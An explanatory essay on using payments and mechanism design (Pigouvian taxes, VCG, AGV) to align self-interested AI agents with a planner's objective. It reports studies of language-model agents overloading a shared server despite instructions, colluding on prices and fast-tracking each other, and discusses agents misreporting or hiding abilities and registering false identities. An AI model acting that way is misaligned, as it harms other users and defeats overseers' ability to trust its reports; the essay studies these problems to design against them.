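# Using payments to align self-interested AI agents with a planner's objective: externalities, transfers and their limits

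## Externalities, transfers and what the planner must assume

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and works back to the rules that would bring it about. For most of its history, those rules were for people and firms, such as bidders at an auction, factories under a pollution tax, or neighbours deciding whether to pay for a bridge. Researchers have begun to apply the same tools to AI agents, programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal and that now share servers, bid for advertising space and divide up jobs. A planner sets the rules and the payments but does not choose the agents' actions. It tries to set the payments so that each agent, considering only its own payoff, does what the whole group needs.

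The difficulty lies in who knows what. In the version that Grassi (2025), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, sets out, the planner knows the system loss, a number that measures how far the joint result falls short of what it wants. Each agent knows its own cost of acting, and nobody else does. Adding the two gives the global loss:

global loss = system loss(x₁, …, x_N) + C₁(x₁) + … + C_N(x_N)

Here xᵢ is agent i's action and Cᵢ its private cost. The planner wants to minimise this total but cannot see the costs, and an agent that expects the planner to act on its answer has a reason to misreport them. The planner also lacks the authority to dictate actions. Grassi points out that if it had that authority and knew the costs, the scheme would be distributed computation and offer no informational advantage. The planner does control the transfer, a payment to or from an agent.

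Transfers are meant to address externalities, the effects of one agent's choice on others, or on the shared loss, that the agent does not itself bear. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, trace many of the AI safety literature's accounts of collateral damage to agents taking the private benefit of an action without paying an appropriate cost for the harm.

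### Two agents on one server

Suppose two agents send loads x₁ and x₂ to the same server. A unit of work is worth 12 to the agent that sends it, and every unit suffers a delay that grows with the total load, so agent i earns

12xᵢ − xᵢ(x₁ + x₂).

Agent 1 takes x₂ as given and raises its load until a further increase would add nothing to its payoff, which happens where 12 − 2x₁ − x₂ = 0, or x₁ = 6 − x₂/2. Agent 2 does the same, taking x₁ as given, and both conditions hold only when each load is 4. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Each agent earns 16. Social welfare, the sum of all values minus costs, excluding transfers, is 32.

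Welfare depends only on the total load t and equals 12t − t², which peaks at t = 6 with a value of 36. Both agents would do better with loads of 3 each, which would earn each of them 18. Neither agent would choose that load on its own, because an extra unit from agent 1 delays all of agent 2's work and lowers agent 2's payoff by x₂, a loss that agent 1's own payoff does not include.

The price of anarchy measures this waste as the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, here 36/32, or 1.125. The measure goes back to *Worst-case Equilibria*, where Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou asked how much performance the internet loses because its users act selfishly and no authority coordinates them. The loss here is one ninth of the optimum, and it grows with the number of agents. The lecture notes *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* solve the same game for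 any number of players n, and with the server's numbers each player chooses 12/(n + 1). Welfare would fall to 20 with five agents and to about 12 with ten, while the optimum stays at 36.

In those notes, the players are firms choosing how much to produce, and the "optimum" is a cartel. The firms gain by producing less, which raises the price their customers pay. Whether restraint among agents is good therefore depends on whose interests the planner's objective includes.

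Language-model agents run into this problem. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a simulated server with 20 teraflops of computing power per round, and let each ask for between 2 and 8. When the requests came to more than 20, a throttling rule multiplied each of them by (20/total)². Five requests for 8 therefore leave every agent with 2, half of what each would have received if all had asked for 4. But for an agent that wants as much compute as it can get in a round, asking for 8 is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. If the other four ask for 4, for example, an agent that asks for 8 gets about 5.6. In the two-agent game, by contrast, the equilibrium load of 4 is best only if the other agent also chooses 4.

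All three versions of the prompt instructed the agents to do their own task well and to avoid throttling, but with different priorities. Agents throttled the server less when the prompt put the system first, or left the order open, than when it put their own task first. No version stopped the throttling, although the agents saw a report of allocations and cuts after every round. The runs lasted only five rounds, and agents with two conflicting goals are not purely self-interested. Still, the result is consistent with the arithmetic, since asking agents to be considerate does not change the allocation rule.

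### Pigou's tax

The classic remedy is to change the payoffs. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Arthur Pigou observed that industrialists consider the private product of an investment and ignore its effects on other people. Factory smoke dirties a town's washing, rabbits from one landowner's game preserve enter the neighbour's fields, and motor cars wear out the roads. Some effects are beneficial, as when a lamp at a private door lights the street. Pigou proposed taxes on harmful activities and bounties on helpful ones, and pointed to the British petrol duty, whose proceeds went to the roads. He never used the word "externality", as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, but a tax equal to the harm done is now called a Pigouvian tax.

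In the server example, the Pigouvian tax is 3 per unit, which equals the delay that one more unit imposes on the other agent at the optimum. Suppose utility is quasilinear, so an agent's payoff is its value for the outcome plus the transfer it receives, and that agents have no budget limit. Agent 1 then solves 12 − 3 − 2x₁ − x₂ = 0, agent 2 solves the corresponding equation, and both choose 3, which raises welfare to 36. But the agents are worse off than before the tax, because each earns 18 from the server and pays 9 in tax, leaving 9 instead of the earlier 16. They come out ahead only if the planner returns the revenue as a lump sum of 9 each.

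The refund must be a lump sum, an amount the agent cannot influence. If the planner instead gave each agent half of the revenue, an agent would recover half of its own tax. The effective rate would fall to 1.5, the loads would settle at 3.5 and welfare at 35. One way to avoid this is to give agent 1 the tax that agent 2 pays, and vice versa. This also achieves budget balance, since payments among the agents sum to zero and the planner neither subsidises nor collects. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) builds a similar scheme for very large populations. Each agent pays or receives the gap between its own action and the average action, multiplied by a price that depends on an outcome everyone can observe. The payments sum to zero because the gaps do.

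A further requirement is voluntary participation, which means that no agent does worse by joining than by staying out. Whether the tax without a refund meets this requirement depends on what staying out means. An agent that would otherwise have no server gains 9, while one that could have kept using the server untaxed loses 7. With the refund, both are better off. This looks easy in the server example because the planner already knows the game. When the planner has to get agents to reveal their private values, efficiency, budget balance and voluntary participation cannot in general all hold at once. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) restates this limit for trade between two parties.

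Ng and colleagues note that a Pigouvian authority needs enough information to price the harm quite accurately, as well as the power to collect the tax. A planner that measured the harm on the untaxed server, where each load is 4, would find a harm of 4 per unit. A tax of 4 reduces the loads too far, to 2⅔, while a tax of 2 leaves part of the harm unpriced. Welfare is about 35.6 in both cases, so a modest error in the tax reduces welfare only slightly in this game.

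The planner can avoid guessing by charging each agent x₁x₂, the delay it causes the other. Agent 1's best load is then 6 − x₂, so the total is 6 in every equilibrium. To set this charge, the planner needs meter readings and the delay formula, but not the value of a unit of work, which is 12 here. The charge doesn't determine how the agents split the total, so loads of 5 and 1 are an equilibrium, as are 3 and 3. A payment equal to the effect of an agent's choice on everyone else, plus a term the agent cannot influence, is called a Groves transfer. Its gradient gives the per-unit price of each action.

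### Coase's bargain

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to the habit of asking how to restrain whoever does the harm. He argued that the problem is reciprocal, because sparing the victim injures the other side. In his example, a cattle-raiser's animals stray into a farmer's crops, and adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 worth. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to give up that steer, so keeping it means forgoing the payment. The law determines who pays whom, but under both rules he keeps the steer only if the meat is worth the cost, so the herd is the same size.

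Sometimes the victim should be the one to give way. If a field earns its farmer $2 net and cattle do $3 of damage there, the farmer and the cattle's owner both gain from a deal to leave it uncultivated. A charge for damage alone leaves out this option.

All this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called very unrealistic. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. On the server, two agents could skip the planner and agree on loads of 3, which would earn each of them 18. But if agent 2 keeps to 3, agent 1 does best by sending 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and leaves agent 2 with 13.5. Someone therefore has to enforce the bargain, and a server with hundreds of users would need a great many of them. Ng and colleagues present tradable permits as a way to apply Coase's idea. The planner would issue permits for 6 units of load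 and let the agents trade them. It would then have to know the right quantity, instead of the right price as under Pigou's approach.

### Reports or actions

Payments can support two different designs. In one, the agents report what they know and the planner decides. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025) lists the standard parts of such a mechanism: the messages that agents may send to a central authority, a function that turns those messages into an outcome, and a payment rule for each agent. On the server, each agent would state what a unit of work is worth to it, and the planner would set both loads. The agents may lie, however. A mechanism has dominant-strategy incentive compatibility if reporting truthfully is best for each agent whatever the others do. The VCG (Vickrey–Clarke–Groves) mechanism, which charges each agent for the harm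 its presence does to others, has this property. Ghoroghi explains a weaker, Bayesian version, in which reporting truthfully is best given what an agent believes about the others' private information. A mechanism can meet this weaker condition under one set of beliefs but not under another.

In the other design, the agents report nothing. The planner announces a rule for paying for results, the agents act, and the planner applies the rule. The server tax and Grassi's scheme both work this way. In Grassi's scheme, the planner prices only the system loss and each agent subtracts its own cost in private, so the agents' knowledge affects the outcome through their actions. The guarantee is usually weaker than in the design with reports. Even with the server tax, agent 1's best load is 4.5 − x₂/2, which depends on agent 2's load, so the good outcome is an equilibrium that the agents have to find.

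An AI agent may well report its abilities in an evaluation and then go to work, so it can misreport and then disobey the instruction based on its false report. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, therefore require honesty and obedience together. Their payment rules have to deter the agent from misreporting, from disobeying, and from doing both.

### What a payment to an AI agent can be

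When an agent works for a person or a company, the planner can make the payment in money to the agent's owner. This affects the agent's behaviour only to the extent that the owner has built or instructed it to pursue profit. An agent told to finish the job whatever the expense will not respond to a tax, though its owner will eventually notice the tax.

In a system with a single owner, the planner can issue internal credits that buy computing time or control over what the system does next. Grassi cites an early design by Eric Baum, the Hayek machine, in which agents buy the right to act through a market that conserves money. Credits matter to an agent only because of what they buy. An agent that runs out of credits cannot bid, however useful its next action would have been.

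Training reward, the number that the training process uses to adjust a model's behaviour, is an unusual currency because it has no upper limit and a planner can raise it without spending anything. Bergemann and colleagues rely on both properties, which let a planner outweigh any private motive it knows about. They even represent a prohibition as a payment, with a reward of minus infinity for the forbidden action. But the planner may not know a model's motives, because the model's preferences emerge from pretraining and later adjustments in ways that remain opaque. Using reward to shape a model also need not produce a model that values reward.

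### Six assumptions

The server example works because six things are true of it by construction. Real systems can fail on any of them.

The planner must know its loss and be able to measure it. A tax on load works because the planner can meter load. If the agents can shift the burden to something unmetered, such as from processor time to memory, they escape the tax and the harm continues. Even a perfectly measured loss may be the wrong one to minimise. Grassi uses "alignment" to mean agreement with the planner's objective, and leaves aside whether that objective reflects human values.

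The planner must assume that utility is quasilinear, an assumption that budgets easily violate. If each agent on the server has 6 credits and the tax stays at 3 per unit, each can afford only 2 units, though both want more. Total load drops to 4, so the server is now underused, and welfare drops to 32, the same as when there was no tax and the server was overused.

Values must be private, meaning that each agent's value or cost depends only on what that agent knows. Delay caused by a neighbour does not violate this assumption, since an agent knows what delay costs it. The assumption fails when one agent knows something about the value of another's work that the other does not, for instance that the data set both are processing is corrupt. The second agent can then report its estimate honestly and still mislead the planner.

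The planner must assume that the agents actually optimise, and the experiments on this are discouraging. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents decide in each round whether to try for a resource with room for only some of them. When there was room for fewer than about half, the least sophisticated population overloaded it least, and the diverse populations that learned from experience did worse. With more room, the order reversed. The models were tiny (124 to 410 million parameters), they predicted digits instead of planning, and Johnson had built the right rate of access into the simplest agents. The study is therefore weak evidence of how a frontier model would play, but it shows that adding learning need not bring a group closer to the outcome a planner wants.

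Agents can also use too little of a resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes agents that submitted jobs to two simulated servers. One server had failed and then recovered, but the shared capacity report still listed it as unavailable, and some of the recovered capacity went unused. A planner that assumed selfish optimisers would expect crowding and tax the server, which is the opposite of what those agents needed.

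The planner must also assume that agents optimise separately. Under a tax of 3 with no refund, two server agents that act as one cut their total load to 4.5. Together they keep 20.25 instead of 18, while social welfare drops from 36 to 33.75. The pair already takes account of the delay it causes itself, so the tax charges it twice for the same harm. Huang and colleagues found that seller agents could drift into colluding on high prices even without an explicit channel for coordination, and that warnings in the instructions were often not enough to stop them. In another of their simulations, agents could pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue for cheap computing time, and pairs of agents could end up using this fee to fast-track each other while the rest waited.

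Finally, the planner must commit to its payments and be able to fund them. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer can commit to a reward schedule before the agent reports anything. Without that commitment, an agent that reveals how much it can do may face harsher terms later, so it has good reason to hide its ability. Funding becomes a constraint when the planner pays agents instead of charging them. A bounty of 3 for every unit that an agent stays below a load of 4 produces the same loads as the tax, but it costs the planner 6 and tempts agents to inflate the baseline. Coase noted that a cattle-raiser might similarly enlarge the herd so that the farmer would pay more to shrink it. Grassi's mechanism gives up budget balance, so whoever runs it needs either a source of funds or a currency that costs nothing to issue.

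## The VCG mechanism: charging each agent for the harm it does to others

The planner could calculate the server tax because it knew what a unit of work was worth. Usually only the agents know that, so the planner has to rely on their reports. Suppose a planner has two compute slots and three agents that each want one. If the slots are free and go to the agents with the highest reports, every agent reports an enormous number. If the winners pay what they report, each agent tries to report slightly more than the highest losing report, and spends effort guessing what the others will report.

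The VCG mechanism removes both temptations. It is named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who worked out its parts in papers published in 1961, 1971 and 1973.

### Deriving the payment

Let vᵢ(o) be agent i's true value for an outcome o, and wᵢ(o) the value it reports. The planner picks the outcome o* with the highest total of reported values. Agent i cares about vᵢ(o*) plus its transfer, whereas the planner cares about everyone's value. The difference between the two is what the other agents get, so the planner pays agent i that amount:

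tᵢ = (sum of wⱼ(o*) over all agents j other than i) + hᵢ

The term hᵢ may depend on the other agents' reports but not on agent i's. This is the Groves transfer from the server example, applied to reports instead of actions.

The proof that truth is a dominant strategy takes only a few lines. Agent i's payoff is

vᵢ(o*) + (sum of the others' wⱼ(o*)) + hᵢ,

and it cannot influence hᵢ. The planner chooses o* to maximise wᵢ(o) plus the same sum over the others. If agent i reports its true values, the planner therefore maximises exactly what agent i wants maximised. Any other report can at best lead to an equally good outcome. Nothing in the argument requires the others to be honest, so truth is best whatever they report. If all agents are truthful, the outcome also maximises social welfare. The proof does assume quasilinear utility, which some automated bidders lack.

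With hᵢ set to zero the scheme is ruinous. Let the three agents value a slot at 10, 7 and 4. The planner would pay them 7, 10 and 17, a total of 34, to allocate slots worth 17. Clarke's choice of hᵢ subtracts the most that the others could have had without agent i. The transfer then becomes a charge:

payment by i = (others' best total without i) − (others' total at o*)

| Agent | Value of a slot | Others' total without it | Others' total with it | Payment | Net gain |
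|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Each winner pays 4 because its presence keeps agent 3 from getting a slot it values at 4. Agent 2 could report 100 and still pay 4. If it understates its value as 3, it loses the slot and its gain of 7 − 4 = 3. If agent 3 reports 8, it displaces agent 2 and pays 7 for a slot it values at 4. With a single slot, the rule reduces to Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

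When no agent has a negative value for any outcome, Clarke's version also satisfies voluntary participation, since an agent's net gain is the amount by which its presence raises total welfare. The rule can still look unfair. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give an example with two identical items. The first bidder offers 12 for one item and 13 for both, and the second offers 12 for one and 20 for both. Each wins one item, but the first pays 8 and the second pays 1, because a second item would be worth 8 to the second bidder and only 1 to the first.

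Truthful reports also reveal each agent's maximum price to the planner, and an agent may fear that the planner will use this in later dealings. Ng and colleagues describe a randomised version, the exponential VCG mechanism, that limits how much the chosen outcome can reveal about any one agent's report. It picks an outcome at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with total reported value, so it occasionally picks one that is not the best. It also adjusts the payments so that truthful reporting remains each agent's best strategy.

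### Why no other payment will do

*Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) proves that, if agents may hold any values at all, the mechanisms that give every agent a dominant strategy and always reach an efficient outcome are exactly the Groves mechanisms. In these, each agent's transfer equals the others' reported total value for the chosen outcome, plus a term that the agent's own report does not affect. A planner therefore cannot keep both properties by switching to a cheaper payment of another form.

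Ausubel and Milgrom prove a version, due to Bengt Holmström, that holds even when the agents' possible values are more restricted. The set of possible value functions must include zero, and a smooth path within the set must connect any two of them. If losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything, VCG with Clarke's payment is then the only efficient mechanism in which telling the truth is always optimal. In the proof, one agent's value rises gradually from zero. Because truth is optimal at every point, the agent's payoff grows at a rate that depends only on what it is allocated, and efficiency fixes the allocation. Two such mechanisms that give the agent the same payoff at zero must therefore give it the same payoff at every later point.

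Groves transfers can't always be made to balance the budget. An example with one slot and two agents, whose values can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, shows why. The two transfers add up to total welfare plus h₁ plus h₂, where h₁ depends only on agent 2's report and h₂ only on agent 1's. For the transfers to always sum to zero, welfare would have to be the sum of one part that depends only on agent 1's value and another that depends only on agent 2's. Then welfare at values (0, 0) plus welfare at (10, 10) would equal welfare at (10, 0) plus welfare at (0, 10). But the first sum is 10 and the second is 20, so no choice of h₁ and h₂ balances the budget for all values.

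### A trade that the planner has to fund

The payments for the compute slots leave a surplus of 8, which the planner can keep, but in a trade they leave a deficit. Suppose a seller can supply something at a cost of 3, a buyer values it at 8, and nobody pays anything if they do not trade. The buyer's participation costs the seller 3, so the buyer pays 3. The seller's participation brings the buyer 8, so the seller receives 8. Each gains 5, but the trade creates only 5 in total, so the planner has to supply the other 5.

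Ng and colleagues work through the general case and try two repairs. The first applies Clarke's formula literally, charging the seller for keeping its own good and paying it nothing for selling. In this example the seller would lose 3 by trading, so it would rather not take part. In the second, the planner buys the good at a price the seller will accept and then auctions it between the two agents, but the planner again ends up subsidising the trade. Ausubel and Milgrom recount that Vickrey had already identified this problem as the basic drawback of his scheme, since a marketing agency would pay suppliers more than it collected from purchasers.

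One might hope to escape by asking for less than a dominant strategy. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, closed off that route for the simplest market. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one object. The two valuations are independent random variables, each known only to its owner, with positive density over intervals that overlap. Under these conditions no mechanism can have all four of these properties:

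- Truthful reporting is best for each side, given its beliefs about the other.
- Each side, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as by staying out.
- Trade happens exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's.
- Nobody outside the trade supplies a subsidy.

The overlap matters because a planner who knew that every buyer valued the object above 5 and every seller valued it below 5 could fix the price at 5 and let them trade.

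Suppose instead that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. Efficient trade then creates an average gain of 1.67 per meeting, and the VCG subsidy is just as large. No efficient mechanism that both sides would join needs a smaller subsidy, because the argument about payoffs growing at a fixed rate also applies here, in expectation. A planner without funds can still post a price of 5 and let each side accept or refuse. Honesty is a dominant strategy, the budget balances and nobody is worse off. But some worthwhile trades are lost, such as one between a seller with a cost of 6 and a buyer with a value of 9, and the average gain falls to 1.25. Giving up a quarter of the gains may well be better than funding the subsidy.

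Initial ownership also affects whether a subsidy is needed. *Coalition-Proof Full Efficient Implementation* (Safronov, 2018) describes earlier work in which agents start with shares of an asset, and efficient trade is possible for some divisions of the shares but not others. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies the same question for two agents and two assets, where the answer also depends on whether the assets are complements or substitutes.

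### Balancing the budget with expected externalities

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the budget, at the price of two other guarantees. Their AGV mechanism pays each agent for the effect that its report has on the others in expectation, instead of the effect it turns out to have. Let Eᵢ be the total value that the other agents can expect, given agent i's report and the known distribution of their values. The transfer is

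tᵢ = Eᵢ − (average of Eⱼ over the other agents).

The transfers sum to zero because the other agents split the payment of each Eᵢ equally. Agent i's report affects only Eᵢ and the outcome, so if it expects the others to be truthful, its interests match expected social welfare and it does best by reporting truthfully.

In the trade with values between 0 and 10, a buyer who reports b causes the seller an expected cost of b²/20, and a seller who reports s brings the buyer an expected value of (100 − s²)/20. When the buyer reports 8 and the seller reports 3, these amounts are 3.20 and 4.55. The buyer therefore pays the seller the sum, 7.75, and the planner contributes nothing. The buyer gains 0.25 and the seller gains 4.75, out of a total gain of 5.

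If the buyer's value is 2, there is no trade, but the buyer still owes 4.75. On average, a buyer with a value of 0 loses 3.33 by taking part, while a seller with a cost of 10 gains only 1.67. No fixed side payment from seller to buyer can make both willing to take part. The shortfall is 1.67, exactly the subsidy that is unavoidable under Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. AGV is therefore much better suited to a planner that can compel its agents to take part, such as the owner of all of them, than to an open market.

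AGV's weaker form of honesty is also a loss. If the buyer with a value of 8 learns that the seller's cost is 3, it can report just over 3. The trade still goes through, and the buyer's payment drops from 7.75 to about 5. Under VCG, the same knowledge wouldn't help the buyer, since it pays 3 either way. AGV therefore gives agents a reason to spy on each other. It also requires the planner to know the distribution of values to compute any payment.

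### Collusion and false names

Under VCG, no agent can gain by misreporting alone, but several agents can gain by misreporting together. Suppose there are two slots. Agent C values the pair at 10 and a single slot at nothing, while A and B each want one slot and value it at 4. If all three are honest, C gets the pair and pays 8. If A and B both bid 10 instead, they outbid C and each win a slot. A pays nothing, because the others' best total reported value without A is 10, and B still gets a reported 10 when A is present. B pays nothing for the same reason. Compared with honest bidding, welfare falls from 10 to 8, the planner's revenue falls from 8 to zero, and A and B gain 4 each.

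The plan needs both agents to bid 10. If A bids 10 and B stays at 4, they still win, but A pays 6 for a slot worth 4 and B pays nothing. Once B has committed to bidding 10, A gains nothing by backing out, because its slot is free whether it bids 4 or 10. The two don't have to pay each other, so the planner has little to detect.

A single agent can do this if it can register twice. Suppose D values one slot at 4 and two at 8. It loses to C if it bids under its own name, but if it uses two names and bids 10 for one slot under each, it wins both slots and pays nothing. Human bidders need shell companies or accomplices for this. Software agents are easy to copy, so a planner that runs VCG among them needs to know who controls each account.

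Ausubel and Milgrom, whose spectrum-licence examples have this structure, trace these weaknesses to bidders like C, for whom items are complements. If C instead valued one slot at 5 and two at 10, the scheme would fail, because when A and B bid 10, each would keep C from a slot worth 5 and so pay 5 for something it values at 4. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if every bidder regards the items as substitutes, losing bidders cannot profit by colluding and no bidder profits from using extra names. If even one bidder does not, the problems return for some values of the others. Computing jobs can easily violate the condition, since a job that needs both a processor and a block of memory gets nothing from either alone.

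Substitutes do not prevent every kind of collusion. In the example with values 10, 7 and 4, agents 1 and 2 could pay agent 3 a small sum to report zero. They would save 8 between them. The slots would still go to the agents who value them most, so the planner would lose revenue but no welfare.

Honest bidding can also leave the planner with no revenue. If A and B really do value a slot at 10 each, they win and pay nothing, even though C was willing to pay 10 for the pair. Without B, the planner would collect 10 from whoever won. Ausubel and Milgrom consider this the decisive objection to VCG for most practical uses. They argue that computational difficulty cannot explain why VCG is so rare, since buyers have run other package auctions, for Chilean school milk and London bus routes. The free slots also distort decisions made before the auction. If A and B merged into one agent, it would have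 to pay C's 10, so a merger is profitable only if it creates more than 10 of new value. For a planner that pays in internal credits, revenue may hardly matter, but the incentive for agents to stay separate is still a problem.

Safronov shows that AGV is also vulnerable to collusion, and designs a replacement. In his example, a city can build a park near agents 1 and 3 or near agent 2. Each agent values a nearby park at 8 or 20 with equal probability. If agents 1 and 3 both have the low value, under VCG they can both claim the high one and get the park for certain instead of half the time. Neither pays anything, because neither changes the outcome alone. Under AGV, coordinating their reports raises their combined expected payoff from −1 to 5.5.

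Safronov's planner puts the agents in a fixed order and processes their reports one at a time. After each report, it recalculates every agent's expected payoff. The reporting agent then collects the gain from each other agent whose expected payoff rose and compensates each one whose expected payoff fell. This insures a truthful agent against anything the others may report. Since the payments sum to zero and a coalition cannot take anything from truthful outsiders, the coalition bears the whole loss from a worse decision. In the park example, agents 1 and 3 together expect 15.5 if they are honest and 13.5 if either exaggerates.

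The insurance works only if values are private and independent and the planner has the right distribution for each agent. As under AGV, an agent that learns another's report in advance may gain by misreporting. Voluntary participation requires further assumptions. The scheme also relies on a fixed list of agents with known distributions, and agents using false names corrupt that list.

### When the planner cannot find the best outcome

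VCG requires the planner to find the outcome with the highest total reported value. With many items and agents that want particular bundles, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, show that using a fast heuristic instead and applying the VCG payment formula to its result usually destroys truthfulness.

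In the two-slot example, suppose C values the pair at 10, while A and B each value one slot at 8. The best outcome serves A and B, for a total of 16. But a greedy algorithm that accepts the largest bid that still fits, then the next largest, gives both slots to C. The payment formula then charges C 16, the total value A and B would have received without C, so C loses 6 by reporting honestly. If A instead reports 11, the algorithm serves A first, C's pair no longer fits, and B gets the other slot. A pays 2, the difference between C's 10 and B's 8, for a slot worth 8, and so gains 6.

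A's lie raised welfare from 10 to 16. The VCG formula still ties A's payoff to total welfare, so A gains from a false report only when it leads the algorithm to a better result, measured by A's true value and the others' reports. But each agent now has to guess what the others will report and how the algorithm will respond. Nisan and Ronen give the example of an auction whose algorithm always picks the second-highest bidder. Alice, who values the item most, lowers her bid to get below Bob's. Bob lowers his in turn, and sometimes Carol wins, though she values the item least.

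Some approximations keep truth-telling a dominant strategy. *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) defines an algorithm as maximal in range if it always finds the best outcome within some fixed set of outcomes. One example is selling all the items as a single lot to whoever values it most. The original proof still applies because the planner finds the exact optimum within the smaller set.

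Nisan and Ronen prove that, in auctions of bundles, any truthful mechanism with VCG payments must use an algorithm that is maximal in range on almost all inputs. They also show that any such mechanism that does not fully optimise sometimes withholds an item from the only agent that wants it. For problems such as routing a message at the lowest cost, a truthful VCG-based mechanism with a suboptimal algorithm can produce results arbitrarily far from the best.

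Their solution is the second-chance mechanism. Each agent submits its values together with an appeal, a function that proposes other inputs for the algorithm to try. The planner runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the proposed inputs, then keeps whichever result scores best on the original reports. In the slot example, A would report 8 and submit an appeal that proposes trying its bid at 11. The planner would compare 10 with 16 and choose 16. An agent that has thought of a useful lie does better to report honestly and let the mechanism test the lie. This guarantee is weaker than dominance because it covers only the lies that an agent can think of, but the mechanism also uses the agents' computing power to help solve the planner's problem.

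### When one agent knows another's value

In the earlier example, two agents process the same, possibly corrupt, data set. Suppose agent A values a slot at 6, while agent B would get 10 from it if the data are clean and nothing if they are corrupt. Only A knows which is true. B thinks the odds are even and honestly reports 5, so under ordinary VCG A wins and pays 5. If the data are clean, the slot should have gone to B.

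Asking A about the data makes matters worse. If A says the data is corrupt, the planner sets B's value to zero, gives A the slot and charges it nothing, because A's report implies that B lost nothing. The VCG proof assumed that agent i could not influence the others' reported values. Here A's report changes the planner's estimate of B's value, and therefore A's own payment.

Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, prove that in some settings no payment based on reports alone can fix this. In their example, two agents want a decision x to be close to an unknown state of the world, but each also has a bias towards its own preferred point. Each agent's bias and its evidence about the state are private. Efficiency would require the usual VCG payments if the evidence were public, and a different family of payments if the biases were public. Because an agent can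 move x by misreporting its bias or its evidence, a single payment rule would have to belong to both families, and none does. The result holds even for posterior equilibrium, a fairly weak standard in which no agent regrets having told the truth after learning what the others knew, provided they were truthful too.

Their remedy is for the planner to allocate based on the reports but compute the transfers only after evidence about the state arrives. In the slot example, suppose an audit later reveals whether the data were clean. If A falsely said "corrupt" and took the slot, it must pay the 10 that B lost, which leaves it at −4. It would have ended at 0 had it told the truth.

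If the planner eventually observes the true state, truthful reporting is a posterior equilibrium. If the agents' payoffs are linear in the state, an estimate that is right on average is enough. If the estimate only improves with more data, and payoffs and beliefs vary smoothly enough, the most an agent can gain by misreporting shrinks towards zero. In the example with biased agents, each agent in expectation pays for pulling the decision towards its own bias and receives money for evidence that changes the estimate.

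Claudio Mezzetti had earlier proposed having agents report their realised payoffs in a second round and basing the transfers on those reports. Bergemann and colleagues note that agents may not be able to observe their payoffs, and that they have no positive reason to report them correctly, since the second report does not affect their own transfer. The planner avoids both problems by collecting the data itself. Bergemann and colleagues apply this idea to text that a language model generates on behalf of several parties, where follow-up questions and reading time could reveal what the user wanted.

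However, the later data must arrive no matter what the planner decides. If running B's job is the only way to learn whether the data set is clean, A can take the slot and nobody will ever find out. Online advertising has a similar problem. Charging per click works when all ads have the same unknown click rate, but Bergemann and colleagues find that per-click payments can be manipulated when each ad has its own rate.

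### Decisions that unfold over time

An agent that takes a server now may also affect who can use it later. Suppose A's job needs the server for two rounds and is worth 8. B needs only the first round, for a job worth 4, and C needs only the second, for a job worth 5. A planner that auctions each round separately would sell A the first round for 4, since B is the only rival present, and the server would still be occupied when C needed it. The right decision is to serve B and then C, for a total value of 9 instead of 8.

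The standard model for such problems is a Markov decision process. In each round the system is in some state, the planner takes an action, the agents receive rewards that depend on both, and the system moves at random to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it can be expected to produce. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimism meets VCG*, state the dynamic price in these terms:

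payment by i = (others' value under the policy that is best for them) − (others' value under the policy that is best for everyone)

This is Clarke's payment with policies in place of outcomes, and the two are the same when there is only one round. In the example, A would have to pay 9 to run, so its job, worth 8, does not run. B pays 3 and C pays 4. If the planner knows how the system moves from state to state, the dynamic mechanism is efficient, no truthful agent loses by joining, and truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

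In that model only the planner acts. Ng and colleagues consider agents that act and learn for themselves, and run a VCG mechanism at every time step. Each agent reports how much it values every possible joint action, the planner picks the joint action with the highest total, and each agent pays for the harm it does to the others. The guarantee is weaker, since truthful reporting is only guaranteed to be best for an agent if the others are truthful too. The agents also have to agree on what a "value" includes.

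Ng and colleagues illustrate this with two agents at the mouth of a narrow tunnel that leads to a treasure, worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these figures, the first agent goes in, as it should, and pays 90. But suppose the first agent anticipates the payment and reports only its net gain of 10, while the second ignores payments and reports 90. The mechanism then sends in the second agent, which pays 10, even though both agents reported what they considered their true values. A short planning horizon also distorts reports, since an agent that looks 50 steps ahead puts no value on a treasure 100 steps away.

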